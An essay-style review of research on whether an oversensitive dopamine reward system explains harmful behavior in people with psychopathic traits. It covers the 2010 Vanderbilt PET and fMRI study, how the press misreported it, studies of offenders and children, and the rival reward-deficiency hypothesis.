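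Good evidence supports parts of the model. *Adaptive Cost-Benefit Control Fueled by Striatal Dopamine* (Frank, 2025), a review of later research, reports that stimulating D2 neurons in risk-seeking rodents while they were choosing made them pick the safe option. People who took levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, gambled more when they could win money but not when they could only lose it. As the model predicts, dopamine drugs also make people better at telling an option that pays off 80% of the time from one that pays off 70% of the time, but worse at telling a 30% option from a 20% one. Frank says researchers have replicated this pattern more than ten times.

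It is much less certain that this applies to psychopathy. In these experiments, the downsides of a choice, such as effort, risk and lost rewards, fall on the animal or person making it, so the results don't show that dopamine reduces the weight of harm to someone else. Frank acknowledges that D2 neurons' role in avoiding downsides is more controversial than dopamine's role in pursuing reward. He also notes that some drugs acting on these neurons change how much effort deters an animal without changing its sensitivity to reward, so the two can change separately. Pessiglione suggests instead that dopamine increases the weight of reward and serotonin reduces the weight of effort, though he calls such links speculative.

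Another difficulty is that an unusually strong response in the nucleus accumbens would not establish that a person gives benefits more weight when choosing. Collins and Frank place the G and N neurons mainly in the dorsal striatum. The nucleus accumbens is in the ventral striatum, where they place the part of the model that predicts rewards.

### Why wouldn't a strong drive also make people kinder?

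People enjoy the approval, gratitude and affection that kindness brings, and many enjoy seeing someone else happy. If a psychopath's brain amplifies every reward, it should amplify these too, and he should be unusually eager to earn them.

Adding approval to the choice rule can change the man's decision. Suppose he would gain 4 points of respect and affection by leaving his friend's money alone. The net reward for taking it is then 6, and with an a of 1.5 the total is 9 − 3 − 9 = −3, so he refrains. He would steal only if a were above 2.

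The objection is even stronger if concern for others itself works as a reward, so that a friend's welfare is one of the things the man wants. Then a multiplies H as well as R. In the example of the serious harm that carries no risk of punishment, the gain is 10 and the harm is 12. An ordinary person's total is 10 − 12 = −2, and the total for a man with an a of 1.5 is 1.5 × (10 − 12) = −3. His strong drive makes him less likely to do it, and no increase in a could make the total positive.

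The brain may value different rewards in a similar way. Pessiglione writes that the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, signals the value of food, money and social rewards alike. If this signal were amplified, the effect would be hard to confine to selfish rewards.

For the reward account to work, the drive must therefore be stronger for some rewards than for others. One possibility is that it is excessive for money, sex, drugs and status but not for affection or other people's happiness. This would explain the behavior, but a man who responds strongly to everything except other people's welfare also has a social deficit, and the account was meant to explain the behavior without one. Another possibility is that the drive depends on how vivid the cues are. Dopamine makes the signs of a reward attractive, and cash on a table is a more vivid sign than the gratitude a friend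 might feel next month. If so, the man should be kind when the reward for kindness is immediate and obvious, and selfish when it is distant.

The opponent-actor model suggests a third option, in which the brain treats harm to others as something to avoid, and dopamine weakens the influence of all such outcomes. A person could then love praise and gratitude and still ignore the damage he does. But he would also disregard his own pain, so this explanation is closer to general insensitivity than to a pure excess of desire.

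Drug experiments haven't shown which of these is right. Crockett and colleagues gave levodopa or a placebo to 86 volunteers before the shock task. If dopamine simply made money more attractive, κ should have fallen for both the self and the stranger, but neither value changed significantly. Levodopa did reduce the extra weight people gave to a stranger's pain over their own, and those who took it gave the stranger about ten more shocks over the whole task. The effect was modest (p = 0.04), and a single dose in healthy people may not resemble a lifelong difference in dopamine. A general boost to selfish rewards also would not explain both of the findings that Crockett and colleagues cite from other research, one study in which levodopa made people more selfish with money and another in which raising background dopamine made them more averse to inequality.

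In a parallel experiment with 89 volunteers, citalopram, an antidepressant that increases serotonin activity, changed both values of κ. It raised the price people put on each shock to themselves from 35 to 60 pence, and on each shock to the stranger from 44 to 73 pence. So a brain chemical can change how much weight people give to both their own pain and another person's. This makes a general insensitivity to bad consequences a biologically plausible alternative to the explanation based on a strong drive for reward.

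### Predictions that could tell the explanations apart

If reward hypersensitivity explains why some psychopathic people harm others, four things should follow.

1. They should pursue rewards unusually hard even when there is no victim. The best tests offer only gains, because a person with little fear also does more than others when losses are possible. *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance* found that separate sensitivities to reward and punishment best explained the choices of 369 people, so researchers can look for an excess in one without the other, subject to the problem of scale. One early result goes the wrong way. *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy* cites a learning study in which people with more of some psychopathic traits gave less weight to the chance of reward, and also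 less weight to social information.

2. They should respond normally to other people's distress, at least when they have nothing to gain by ignoring it, which studies of empathy can examine. In the shock task, they should accept more pain for money whoever receives it, and a stranger's pain should keep its usual weight relative to their own. A selective fall in the weight of the stranger's pain would count against the account.

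3. The excess should go with impulsive-antisocial traits more than with affective-interpersonal ones, because little concern for others is enough to explain callousness without any unusual desire. A study of people with dementia, *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy*, supports the second half of this claim. Patients who were less averse to shocking others had more egocentric and callous-unemotional traits, but not more antisocial ones. It was a small study, and traits that appear with brain disease may have different causes from traits that a person has had since childhood.

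4. They should do less harm when there is less to gain from it. Removing the gain entirely is a weaker test than it sounds, because anyone with even a little concern for others should then refrain, and a person who still does harm may enjoy it or may not have stopped to think. Small gains are more informative. If an act does 9 points of harm and carries no punishment, an ordinary person needs a gain of more than 9 to do it, a person with a strong drive needs more than 6, and a person with little concern needs more than 3.6. A gain of 5 would therefore tempt only the person with little concern.

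## Do people with impulsive-antisocial traits release more dopamine to reward?

The most direct evidence for the reward account comes from a Vanderbilt University study of community volunteers, *Mesolimbic Dopamine Reward System Hypersensitivity in Individuals With Psychopathic Traits* (Buckholtz, Treadway and colleagues, 2010). Volunteers with stronger impulsive-antisocial traits released more dopamine in the nucleus accumbens after taking amphetamine. Their nucleus accumbens also responded more strongly when they had a chance to win money.

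The researchers expected dopamine release to be linked to impulsive-antisocial traits in particular. Psychopathic people are unusually likely to develop drug problems, and addictive drugs act on the dopamine system. Impulsive antisociality, as measured by the PPI, is associated with aggression and drug abuse inside and outside prison, but fearless dominance is not. If an over-reactive dopamine system contributes to these problems, it should be related to impulsive antisociality but not fearless dominance.

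### Dopamine release after amphetamine

Thirty volunteers had PET scans on two days, once after a placebo and once after 0.43 milligrams of amphetamine per kilogram of body weight (about 30 milligrams for a 70-kilogram person). They did not know which they had taken. The tracer, fallypride, attaches to D2 and D3 dopamine receptors, where it competes with the dopamine that amphetamine releases.

The result is a fall in binding potential, which is the amount of tracer attached to receptors divided by the amount elsewhere in the tissue. If someone's binding potential in the nucleus accumbens is 20 after the placebo and 18 after amphetamine, the fall is (20 − 18) / 20 = 10%. A larger fall indicates that the drug released more dopamine. Each volunteer needed a placebo scan because people differ in how many receptors are available to begin with.

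Volunteers with higher impulsive antisociality scores had a larger fall in the nucleus accumbens on both sides of the brain. Fearless dominance showed no such link, even at a very lenient statistical threshold. When the researchers compared the two correlations directly, the one for impulsive antisociality was significantly stronger. This comparison was needed because, in a small sample, one correlation can pass a threshold that another narrowly misses.

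None of the volunteers had a history of substance abuse, which removes drug use as an alternative explanation. It also makes the sample less typical, because many people with strong impulsive-antisocial traits abuse drugs, and those who never have may differ in other ways.

### Brain activity before a possible win

Twenty-four volunteers, 18 of whom also had PET scans, did the monetary incentive delay task in an fMRI scanner. They could win between 20 cents and $5 and kept what they won, as Buckholtz explained in an interview for SmartPlanet's *Blame the brain*. The table gives the correlations between the nucleus accumbens response during reward anticipation and the two PPI scores, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the number of volunteers.

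| Side of the nucleus accumbens | Impulsive antisociality | Fearless dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.63 (0.30 to 0.82) | −0.02 (−0.42 to 0.39) |
| Left | 0.44 (0.04 to 0.72) | −0.18 (−0.54 to 0.24) |

Only the correlation on the right, 0.63, remained significant after correction for the number of tests; the correlation on the left was 0.44. But the confidence intervals for the two sides overlap so much that there is little reason to think the effect is specific to the right.

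Neither trait was significantly related to brain activity when the volunteers received feedback about the reward. This fits an excess of "wanting" rather than "liking". But a study of 24 people can easily miss a moderate correlation, so the volunteers may also have differed in how they responded to the money itself.

Among the 18 people who had both kinds of scan, those who released more dopamine after amphetamine tended to have a stronger response on the right before a possible win (r = 0.49). This correlation helps interpret the fMRI result, because fMRI can't detect dopamine. But the 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.78, so the true correlation could be almost zero. The published p-value of 0.02 matches a one-tailed test, which assumes the direction of the effect in advance. A two-tailed test gives about 0.04.

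Impulsive antisociality overlaps with more ordinary traits, such as a love of novelty, that might explain the results on their own. Buckholtz and colleagues therefore adjusted for questionnaire scores on attentional and cognitive impulsiveness, novelty seeking and extraversion. Impulsive antisociality still predicted both dopamine release and the fMRI response. The adjustment does not rule out weak control as an explanation, though, because people with weak control may also struggle to stop an action they have started, which is different from being inattentive or thinking hastily.

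### A strong drive combined with weak sensitivity to others

Buckholtz and colleagues suggest that some people have a lasting tendency to release a lot of dopamine. Signs of a possible reward then activate their reward system too strongly, which makes them more motivated to get the reward. The cause could be midbrain dopamine neurons that fire too readily, or other brain regions that fail to restrain them. In the second case, the strong drive is itself a result of poor control.

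In their model, a strong drive leads to calculated aggression when combined with reduced sensitivity in brain regions that detect other people's emotions and help people learn from bad outcomes. They do not claim that the drive alone is enough to explain psychopathic aggression. In the choice rule described earlier, this combination means a higher weight on reward (a) and lower weights on punishment (b) and harm to others (c).

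Small changes in these weights can together change a person's decision. In the example of the friend's savings, the reward is 10, the expected punishment 3 and the harm 9, so an ordinary person's total is −2 and he leaves the money alone. If a man wants the money somewhat more than most people do (a = 1.15), his total is 11.5 − 3 − 9 = −0.5, and he still leaves it. If he instead cares somewhat less about his friend (c = 0.85), his total is 10 − 3 − 7.65 = −0.65, and he again leaves it. With both differences, his total is 11.5 − 3 − 7.65 = +0.85, and he takes it.

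The model includes deficits in both fear and empathy, so it is less of a rival to the theories based on those deficits than it first appears. The study tested only the part about reward. The researchers took the part about insensitivity to other people's emotions from earlier work, and neither experiment measured how the volunteers responded to anyone's distress.

They also suggest that aggression itself may be rewarding. Rodents release dopamine when they fight, and blocking dopamine in the nucleus accumbens makes them less aggressive. If some people find aggression similarly rewarding, they might hurt someone even when they have nothing else to gain. Hurting the victim would then be part of the attraction, which differs from wanting money or status enough to outweigh real concern for them.

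### How strong is the evidence?

The main fMRI result is uncertain because the sample was small. The usual way to find the interval for a correlation is to convert it to a scale on which the error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

For r = 0.63, z is 0.741. With 24 people, the standard error is 1/√(24 − 3) = 0.218, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.314 to 1.169. Converting back gives correlations from 0.30 to 0.82. At the low end, impulsive antisociality would account for about 9% of the variation in the brain response, and at the high end about 68%.

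The true value is probably nearer the lower end. A correlation of 0.44 was not significant after correction for multiple tests, so a study of this size could report a significant corrected result only if it measured a larger correlation. If the true value were 0.3, every such result would overestimate it by about half or more. A study would need about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, even without the correction.

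The graphs of dopamine release also probably make the relationship look stronger than it is, because they show release only in the parts of the nucleus accumbens where the correlation had already passed a significance threshold. The comparison with fearless dominance avoids this problem because it used the average release across the whole nucleus accumbens.

Findings from samples this small may not replicate, as happened with a later study linking dopamine to aggression. Kolla and Houle (2019), in *Single-Photon Emission Computed Tomography and Positron Emission Tomography Studies*, describe a PET study of 23 healthy people in which those with fewer available D1 dopamine receptors in the limbic striatum reported more physical aggression. The same team repeated the study and did not find the link.

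Amphetamine is also an imperfect substitute for everyday rewards. It makes neurons release dopamine whether or not the person has noticed a reward, so a large release might reflect how the neurons handle dopamine more than how attractive someone finds money or sex. The correlation of 0.49 between the two scans suggests some connection, but they share only about a quarter of their variation. Even different PET measures of dopamine don't always correlate. Berry, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Dopamine Synthesis Capacity is Associated with D2/3 Receptor Binding*, scanned 40 healthy adults and found that how much dopamine a person's brain could make did not predict how much it released after a stimulant. Describing someone as simply having an "overactive dopamine system" is therefore misleading.

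The experiments also gave the volunteers no opportunity to behave antisocially. Taking amphetamine in a laboratory and pressing a button quickly for $5 don't hurt anyone, and the volunteers didn't have to choose between a reward and another person's welfare. At most, the results support one of the reward account's predictions, that people with impulsive-antisocial traits respond strongly to rewards even when there is no victim. They can't show that this response outweighs concern for others or ever leads to a crime.

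### How volunteers became psychopaths in the press

Buckholtz told SmartPlanet that none of the volunteers would have met the criteria for psychopathy, but the interview's headline said that psychopaths are "wired differently." The university's announcement, VUMC News' *Psychopaths’ brains wired to seek rewards*, opened by saying that psychopaths' brains appear wired to pursue reward "at any cost." The study could not have shown this, because it required nothing of the volunteers beyond taking part.

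The fMRI group lacked a diagnosis and also differed from most samples of violent offenders in its sex ratio. According to Health Imaging's *Nature: Brain imaging links reward system with psychopathic traits*, 16 of the 24 were women. This could matter because earlier studies had found excessive card playing in psychopathic men, but Vitale and Newman did not find it in psychopathic women.

VUMC News also quoted Buckholtz as saying that people with high levels of psychopathic traits released almost four times as much dopamine after amphetamine. PsychiatryOnline explained that this compared the highest scorers with the lowest. The journal article reports correlations and does not give this figure. A ratio can exaggerate a difference when one of the numbers is close to zero. For example, falls in tracer binding of 3% and 12% differ by a factor of four but by only nine percentage points. Measured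 release can be negative if binding is higher after amphetamine, and the scale on one of the article's graphs goes down to −20%.

Some reports also got the methods wrong. PsychiatryOnline and TIME's *Driven toward reward without regard for consequence* both said that fMRI had measured dopamine release. Diagnostic Imaging linked psychopathic traits to "high dopamine levels", although the study had measured the change in dopamine after a drug, not people's normal levels. *Psychopathic Traits Linked to Brain Reward System*, a summary from NIH, which funded the study, was much closer to the evidence. It described exaggerated responses to certain rewards in people who scored high on a test of impulsive and antisocial traits.

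The researchers sometimes went beyond their results. In VUMC News, Buckholtz suggested that psychopaths who focus on a possible reward can't shift their attention until they get it. The study didn't test attention, and his suggestion closely resembles Newman's response modulation theory, which doesn't require an unusually strong desire for reward. Buckholtz's co-author David Zald said that the attraction of reward seems to overwhelm a psychopath's sense of risk, which the study didn't test either. Nora Volkow, whose institute funded the work, was more cautious. She told Health Imaging that an antisocial trait may be a driving factor but is "clearly not sufficient to trigger aggressive behaviors".

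### Dopamine in violent offenders

Buckholtz said in 2010 that he wanted to scan imprisoned psychopaths next. Lukkarinen, Tuisku and colleagues still knew of no brain-imaging studies of neurotransmission in psychopathic violent offenders when they published *Aberrant type 2 dopamine receptor availability in criminal psychopathy* in 2023. They scanned 11 men serving sentences for murder and other serious violence in a prison in Turku, Finland. The men's average PCL-R score was 26, so many of them would have scored below the usual cut-off of 30.

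The Finnish team used PET to measure how many D2 receptors were available at rest. The offenders had fewer than healthy controls in the caudate and putamen, which make up most of the dorsal striatum, but not significantly fewer in the nucleus accumbens. The published version of the study, *Aberrant type 2 dopamine receptor availability in violent offenders with psychopathy* (2024), compared the 11 offenders with 17 controls and reported the same difference.

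This doesn't replicate the Vanderbilt result, because the offenders did not take amphetamine and the scans did not measure dopamine release. Low availability can mean that a person has fewer receptors or that dopamine already occupies more of them, and one scan can't distinguish these. Lukkarinen and colleagues suggest that people with low availability may seek out intense experiences to get enough of a reward signal. That is almost the opposite of reward hypersensitivity, since ordinary rewards would have too little effect on such a person. But low availability and reward hypersensitivity could occur together. The Finnish team cites earlier research in which impulsive people had fewer available receptors at rest and also released more dopamine.

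Drug and alcohol use could explain the difference instead, since nearly all the prisoners had a history of substance abuse. *Alcohol and the Brain* cites a meta-analysis of seven studies in which people with alcohol dependence had lower D2 and D3 receptor availability in the striatum than healthy people (effect size −0.78). Lukkarinen and colleagues tried to address this by analysing the prisoners separately. Prisoners who rated themselves as more psychopathic on a questionnaire had fewer available receptors in the nucleus accumbens and amygdala, but PCL-R scores showed no significant link. The questionnaire result could still reflect drug use, because the more impulsive prisoners may also have used more drugs.

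A study of teenagers suggests that low receptor availability is not a general feature of antisocial people. *Extra-striatal D2/3 receptor availability in youth at risk for addiction* used the tracer fallypride to scan 58 people aged about 18. Those with strong externalizing traits, such as impulsiveness, had higher tracer binding in prefrontal and limbic regions, even after adjustment for substance use. These regions differ from those in the Finnish study, so both findings could be correct, but together they don't support a general claim of too much or too little dopamine activity.

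Other chemical evidence is mostly indirect. Kolla and Houle reviewed PET research on antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis that covers many offenders who are not psychopathic, and found only one study that did not concern serotonin. It compared 18 violent men who had the disorder with 18 other men, and half of each group was dependent on alcohol. The violent men had less MAO-A, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, in several brain regions. Among them, those with less MAO-A in the ventral striatum tended to be more impulsive. Less MAO-A might leave more dopamine in the brain, but the enzyme also breaks down serotonin and norepinephrine, so dopamine alone may not explain the result.

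Another study in the same review found the opposite of what this explanation would suggest. Researchers scanned 23 men while they watched a violent film and a neutral one. Men with the high-activity version of the MAO-A gene, who might be expected to break dopamine down faster, released more of it during the violent film. They also behaved more aggressively in a laboratory test afterwards. The study measured dopamine release without using a drug, but a violent film is not clearly a reward.

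The review *Born this way?* describes a similar conflict in research on psychopathy and antisocial behavior. One study found reduced sensitivity to dopamine in antisocial people, while another linked aggression to high dopamine turnover, the rate at which the brain uses and breaks down dopamine. The review suggests that such studies may be detecting differences related to aggression and impulsivity rather than to psychopathy itself. This fits the Vanderbilt finding, which concerned impulsive-antisocial traits and showed no sign of a link to fearless dominance. Later fMRI research is less consistent. *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* cites studies that attribute abnormal reward responses to different groups of traits.

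Chemicals other than dopamine may also be involved. In *Impaired striatal glutamate/GABA regulation in violent offenders with antisocial personality disorder*, Tully, Pereira and colleagues (2024) studied glutamate and GABA, the main chemicals that excite and inhibit neurons in the striatum. An abnormal balance between the two could make the striatum respond unusually to reward even if dopamine release is normal.

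Lukkarinen and colleagues propose that drugs that block dopamine might help treat violent psychopathy. Doctors already use antipsychotics, most of which act on dopamine receptors, to suppress severe aggression. But Dai and Lin (2025) point out in *Dopamine modulation of aggression* that it is not fully clear how the drugs do this. If a violent man becomes calmer on one of them, that does not show that his dopamine system was over-reactive to reward.

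## Has the stronger reward response been found again in offenders, young people and larger samples?

Later research has reproduced only part of the 2010 finding that people with strong impulsive-antisocial traits respond more strongly to a possible reward. Two small studies of adults support it. Most others found no difference or a weaker response, and in the largest study of children, those with behavior disorders responded more strongly only once the reward had arrived. The studies differ in the people they tested, the traits they measured and when they recorded brain activity, so a null result doesn't always contradict the 2010 finding.

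### Money tasks in adults

The closest replication of the 2010 study is a 2012 study by Bjork, Chen and Hommer, who scanned community volunteers as they saw cues for money they had to earn with a response and for money they would get without one. According to *Functional Connectivity of the Nucleus Accumbens across Variants of Callous-Unemotional Traits* (Dugré and Potvin, 2023), those with more severe psychopathic traits had a stronger response in the ventral striatum while they anticipated a reward. *Impulsive-Antisocial Dimension of Psychopathy Linked to Enlargement and Abnormal Functional Connectivity* (Korponay, Pujara and colleagues, 2016) cites both studies as evidence about impulsive-antisocial traits in particular. Two teams have therefore found the effect during reward anticipation and for the same traits, but neither tested offenders.

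For *Neural correlates of reward and loss sensitivity in psychopathy* (2013), Pujara, Motzkin and colleagues scanned 41 male prisoners, 18 of them psychopathic, during a task in which the men gained or lost money. Gains strongly activated the ventral striatum in the sample as a whole, but the psychopathic men's average response did not differ significantly from the other men's. Within the psychopathic group, men with higher PCL-R scores showed a larger difference between their responses to gains and to losses.

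That difference can grow because gains affect a man more or because losses affect him less, and Dugré and Potvin describe the result as more about losses than rewards. The result also comes from only 18 men. With so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.47 to reach the usual significance threshold, so any significant correlation will look large.

The best support from offenders comes from a Dutch study, *Neural connectivity during reward expectation dissociates psychopathic criminals from non-criminal individuals* (Geurts, von Borries and colleagues, 2016). It compared 14 convicted psychopathic patients at a forensic clinic with 20 people who had no criminal record, half with strong impulsive-antisocial traits and half with weak ones. Geurts told OUPblog that the brain's reward center responded more strongly to an expected reward in the patients and the high-trait non-criminals than in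 the low-trait non-criminals.

The study found no difference in reward response between the offenders and the high-trait non-offenders, but the offenders had stronger communication between reward-related parts of the striatum and frontal regions that control behavior. If people who break the law and people who don't can have equally strong responses to reward, a strong response alone can't explain crime. But the study could easily have missed a difference. With groups of 14 and 10 people, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large.

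Sutherland and Fishbein (2017), in *Higher Trait Psychopathy Is Associated with Increased Risky Decision-Making*, expected more psychopathic people to show higher activity in the striatum but found lower activity. Their 28 volunteers, 12 of whom had formerly abused drugs, played a guessing game during PET scans that measured blood flow in the brain. A winning token was hidden in one of six boxes, some blue and some yellow, and players guessed the color of its box. With one yellow box and five blue ones, for example, a bet on yellow might win or lose 90 points and a bet on blue 10. Choosing yellow would then lose an average of 60 points per choice, while choosing blue would gain about 7.

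Volunteers who described themselves as more psychopathic chose the risky color more often in the second of two runs, even after the analysis adjusted for sex and past drug use. In the same run, they had less blood flow, indicating less activity, in the right ventral striatum, which is part of the reward system, and in the right insula, which registers bodily states.

Several limitations weaken this evidence against the 2010 finding. The points were worth no money. Each PET image combined activity from many choices and their outcomes, so the scans could not separate reward anticipation from reward receipt. The questionnaire scale that Sutherland and Fishbein analyzed measures a selfish, uncaring and manipulative attitude, which is closer to the affective-interpersonal traits than to the impulsive-antisocial ones. Their data came from a study of drug use, and they call their results exploratory.

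*Sex Moderates Reward- and Loss-Related Neural Correlates of Triarchic-Model Traits*, a larger study, analyzed scans of 158 people who did the monetary incentive delay task. It found that the links between brain responses and psychopathic traits differed between men and women. A mixed sample could therefore show little or no link even if there is a real one in one sex. The difference also makes the 2010 scans, mostly of women, hard to compare with studies of male prisoners.

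### Drug pictures and food videos

*Psychopathic traits modulate brain responses to drug cues in incarcerated offenders* (Cope, Vincent and colleagues, 2014) found weaker brain responses to pictures of drugs in prisoners with stronger psychopathic traits. Reward hypersensitivity predicts the opposite, because drugs are among the rewards that psychopathic offenders pursue most. The researchers scanned 137 prisoners, 93 of them women, who had all been dependent on methamphetamine, heroin or cocaine. Each prisoner saw 32 pictures of drugs or drug equipment and 32 neutral pictures, such as clouds or a pen, and rated how much craving each one caused.

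Prisoners with higher PCL-R scores showed a smaller increase in activity in response to drug pictures in parts of the striatum, the anterior cingulate and other regions. Factor 2, the impulsive-antisocial half of the PCL-R, accounted for most of this difference, although the 2010 finding would suggest that Factor 2 goes with a stronger response. The evidence for the nucleus accumbens was weak because the reduction there was not significant after correction.

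Cope and colleagues suggest that psychopathic people take drugs for pleasure and develop less craving than others. Clinicians have reported that psychopaths rarely seem to crave drugs in prison. But the prisoners' own ratings don't support this explanation. Prisoners with higher PCL-R scores reported slightly more craving, if anything (r = 0.16, p = 0.06).

Another possibility is that the pictures did not signal an available reward. In the incentive delay task, people who see a cue know they can win money within seconds, but a prisoner who sees a syringe on a screen knows that no heroin will follow. Someone who responds strongly to available rewards might not respond to a picture of a drug they can't get.

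The volunteers' drug histories may also explain the conflict. Cope and colleagues point out that the 2010 and 2012 studies used people without histories of substance use, while all their own participants had been dependent. Denomme, Simard and Shane (2018), in *Neuroimaging Metrics of Drug and Food Processing in Cocaine-Dependence*, propose that the two results could describe different stages. Someone who starts with a very reactive reward system may be more likely to take drugs repeatedly, and years of drug use may then increase the response to drugs and reduce the response to everything else.

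The researchers tested part of this idea by showing 105 people on probation or parole videos of cocaine use and of food. Comparing drugs with food addresses a weakness in the prison study, where a weaker response to drug pictures than to clouds could have reflected a weaker response to all rewards. Among cocaine-dependent people with low PCL-R scores, those who had used hard drugs for longer responded more strongly to drugs relative to food in the caudate, the insula and part of the prefrontal cortex. Among those with high scores, the difference between responses to drugs and food was smaller in people who had used hard drugs for longer.

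Drug use and psychopathic traits interact, so a study that simply subtracts the effect of drug use may give the wrong answer. Denomme and colleagues scanned each person at only one point in life, so their results don't show that a strong reward response came before the drug use. To establish the order, researchers would have to scan young people before they try drugs and follow them for years.

### Does a larger striatum mean a stronger response?

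Several teams have measured the size of the striatum instead of its activity. In 2010, Glenn, Raine and colleagues found that psychopathic people had larger volumes in the putamen, the globus pallidus and part of the caudate, according to *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits*. In *Larger striatal volume is associated with increased adult psychopathy* (2022), Choy, Raine and Schug also reported larger striatal volumes in more psychopathic adults.

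Korponay and colleagues did the most detailed of these studies, with 124 male prisoners in Wisconsin. Men with higher total PCL-R scores had a larger nucleus accumbens. Both of the computer programs the team used to measure volume showed a larger right putamen in men with higher Factor 2 scores, and one also showed a larger nucleus accumbens on both sides. Factor 1 scores had no consistent link to size. Men with higher Factor 1 scores had a smaller right putamen overall but more volume at one spot inside it.

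Other studies disagree about whether these regions are larger or smaller in psychopathic people. The same systematic review cites one study that found the nucleus accumbens was 13% smaller, and another that found a larger left caudate but a smaller left putamen. Some of the disagreement may come from how the volumes were measured. When Korponay and colleagues measured the same men's brains with both programs, the two sets of volumes were only moderately correlated.

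Drug use is another problem, because 68% of the psychopathic prisoners in Wisconsin had been dependent on a substance, compared with 40% of the non-psychopathic ones. The researchers adjusted for whether each man had a history of substance abuse, dependence or neither, but not for which drugs he had taken or for how long, either of which could affect the striatum.

Even a reliable difference in the size of the striatum would be weak evidence of how someone responds to reward. A structural scan measures a region's volume, not how strongly its neurons react to a chance of winning $5 or how much dopamine they receive. A larger striatum might react more to reward, or it might contain more of the cells that suppress actions. The striatum also helps control movement and habits, so its size could be related to impulsive behavior for reasons unrelated to reward. The volume studies fit the idea that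 the striatum matters more to the impulsive-antisocial traits than to callousness, but a lack of control could explain their results as well as a stronger reward response could.

### Children and adolescents

Studies of young people could avoid much of the confounding from drug use. Most measure callous-unemotional traits, such as lack of guilt and indifference to others, which are the childhood counterpart of the affective traits in adult psychopathy. Dugré and Potvin describe the results as inconsistent.

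In healthy adolescents from the community, Huang and colleagues found a correlation between callous-unemotional traits and activity in the ventral striatum during reward anticipation. The correlation was no longer significant once they adjusted for externalizing problems, which include aggression, rule-breaking and impulsive behavior. For example, if callousness correlates at 0.5 with externalizing problems, and externalizing problems correlate at 0.3 with the reward response, callousness will correlate at 0.15 with the reward response even if there is no separate link between them.

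This result fits the reward account, which predicts that a strong response goes with impulsive-antisocial behavior and that callousness needs a different explanation. Other studies of reward anticipation support the account less. Murray and colleagues found no link between the reward response and callous-unemotional traits, and Veroude and colleagues found that young people with more of these traits had less activity in the medial prefrontal cortex but no difference in the ventral striatum.

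Two studies of brain responses to receiving rewards found differences in the dorsal striatum but not in the ventral striatum. In one, White and colleagues found that the dorsal striatum responded less to prediction error in young people with disruptive behavior disorders and strong callous-unemotional traits. This suggests a problem in learning from rewards more than an excessive attraction to them.

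Most of these samples were small, but Hawes and colleagues (2021) analyzed data on 995 young people from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, a large American project that recruited children aged nine and ten. They compared typically developing children with two groups who had disruptive behavior disorders, one with strong callous-unemotional traits and one without. Dugré and Potvin summarize the results as follows:

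| Phase | Disorder with strong callous-unemotional traits | Disorder without strong callous-unemotional traits |
|---|---|---|
| Reward anticipation | Less activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate | Less activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate and in the ventral and dorsal striatum |
| Reward receipt | More activity in the nucleus accumbens and orbitofrontal cortex | More activity in the nucleus accumbens and orbitofrontal cortex |

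This is almost the reverse of the 2010 result, in which people with strong traits differed during anticipation but not at receipt. If activity during anticipation reflects "wanting" and activity at receipt reflects "liking", these children wanted the money less than other children did but enjoyed it more.

Prediction error is another possible explanation. Suppose two children each win $5, but one had expected a 60% chance of winning and the other a 30% chance. The first expected $3 on average, so the win is $2 more than expected. The second expected $1.50, so the win is $3.50 more than expected. A child who doesn't register the cue properly could therefore respond weakly before the reward and strongly after it, without enjoying money more than other children do. Hawes and colleagues' results can't distinguish this from greater enjoyment, but neither explanation requires a child to be excessively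 drawn to signs of reward.

The children were also much younger than the adults in the other studies, and an average for all children with behavior disorders could conceal opposite patterns. Gao and Zhang, cited by Dugré and Potvin, found signs of this in a study of the heart's response to reward. Young people with more callous-unemotional traits responded less to reward if they had faced little social adversity, such as poverty or time in foster care, but more if they had faced a lot. Lykken's division between primary and secondary psychopaths predicts something similar, because only the secondary type has an overactive approach system.

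### Could antisocial people respond too weakly to reward?

The reward-deficiency hypothesis attributes impulsive and antisocial behavior to a blunted response to ordinary rewards. People with a blunted response supposedly get too little satisfaction from everyday pleasures and look for stronger ones, such as drugs, fights or reckless driving. The hypothesis predicts much of the same behavior as reward hypersensitivity, which assumes a stronger brain response to reward instead.

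The hypothesis needs an extra assumption, because lowering the weight on reward in the earlier choice rule makes a man less likely to steal. In the example of the friend's savings, a man who gives reward only 0.6 of the usual weight has a total of 6 − 3 − 9 = −6, compared with −2 for an ordinary person. A weak response could lead to more pursuit if people try to reach a certain level of satisfaction. Someone who needs 10 units of satisfaction and gets 0.6 from each unit of reward has to obtain about 17 units of reward, while other people need 10. Alternatively, the response may be blunted only for mild rewards, so that intense ones stand out.

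*Risky Decisions and Their Consequences* found evidence of a blunted response in boys with both antisocial behavior and substance problems. When they won in a risk-taking game, activity rose significantly in about half as many small units of brain tissue as in a comparison group. Such counts exaggerate differences, because a unit just below the threshold counts as inactive. But a direct comparison also showed that these boys had a weaker response to wins in the anterior cingulate and no stronger response in any region. They were more sensitive to losses and had more symptoms of anxiety and depression.

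The researchers point out that animals that take drugs repeatedly also become less sensitive to reward, and that addiction in people can bring the same low mood. The boys' blunted response may therefore be a result of drug use rather than the reason they began to misbehave. Because drug use can make people more sensitive to drug cues and less sensitive to other rewards, it could explain either a stronger or a weaker reward response.

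Dickison and colleagues in New Zealand tested for a stronger reward response in a much larger sample of adults than most brain-scanning studies use. Of their 231 participants, 210 provided usable data from a reward task. On each of 40 trials, participants chose one of two doors on a screen, and an arrow then showed whether they had won 50 cents or lost 25. The researchers fixed the results in advance so that everyone had 20 wins and 20 losses and ended with $5.

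Electrodes on the scalp recorded the reward positivity, a voltage change about 200 to 300 milliseconds after the arrow appears. Earlier research had linked this signal to activity in the brain's dopamine-related reward circuit. The team combined interviews and questionnaires to score each person on boldness, disinhibition, and the affective and interpersonal features of psychopathy. They expected bold, disinhibited and manipulative people to have a larger signal.

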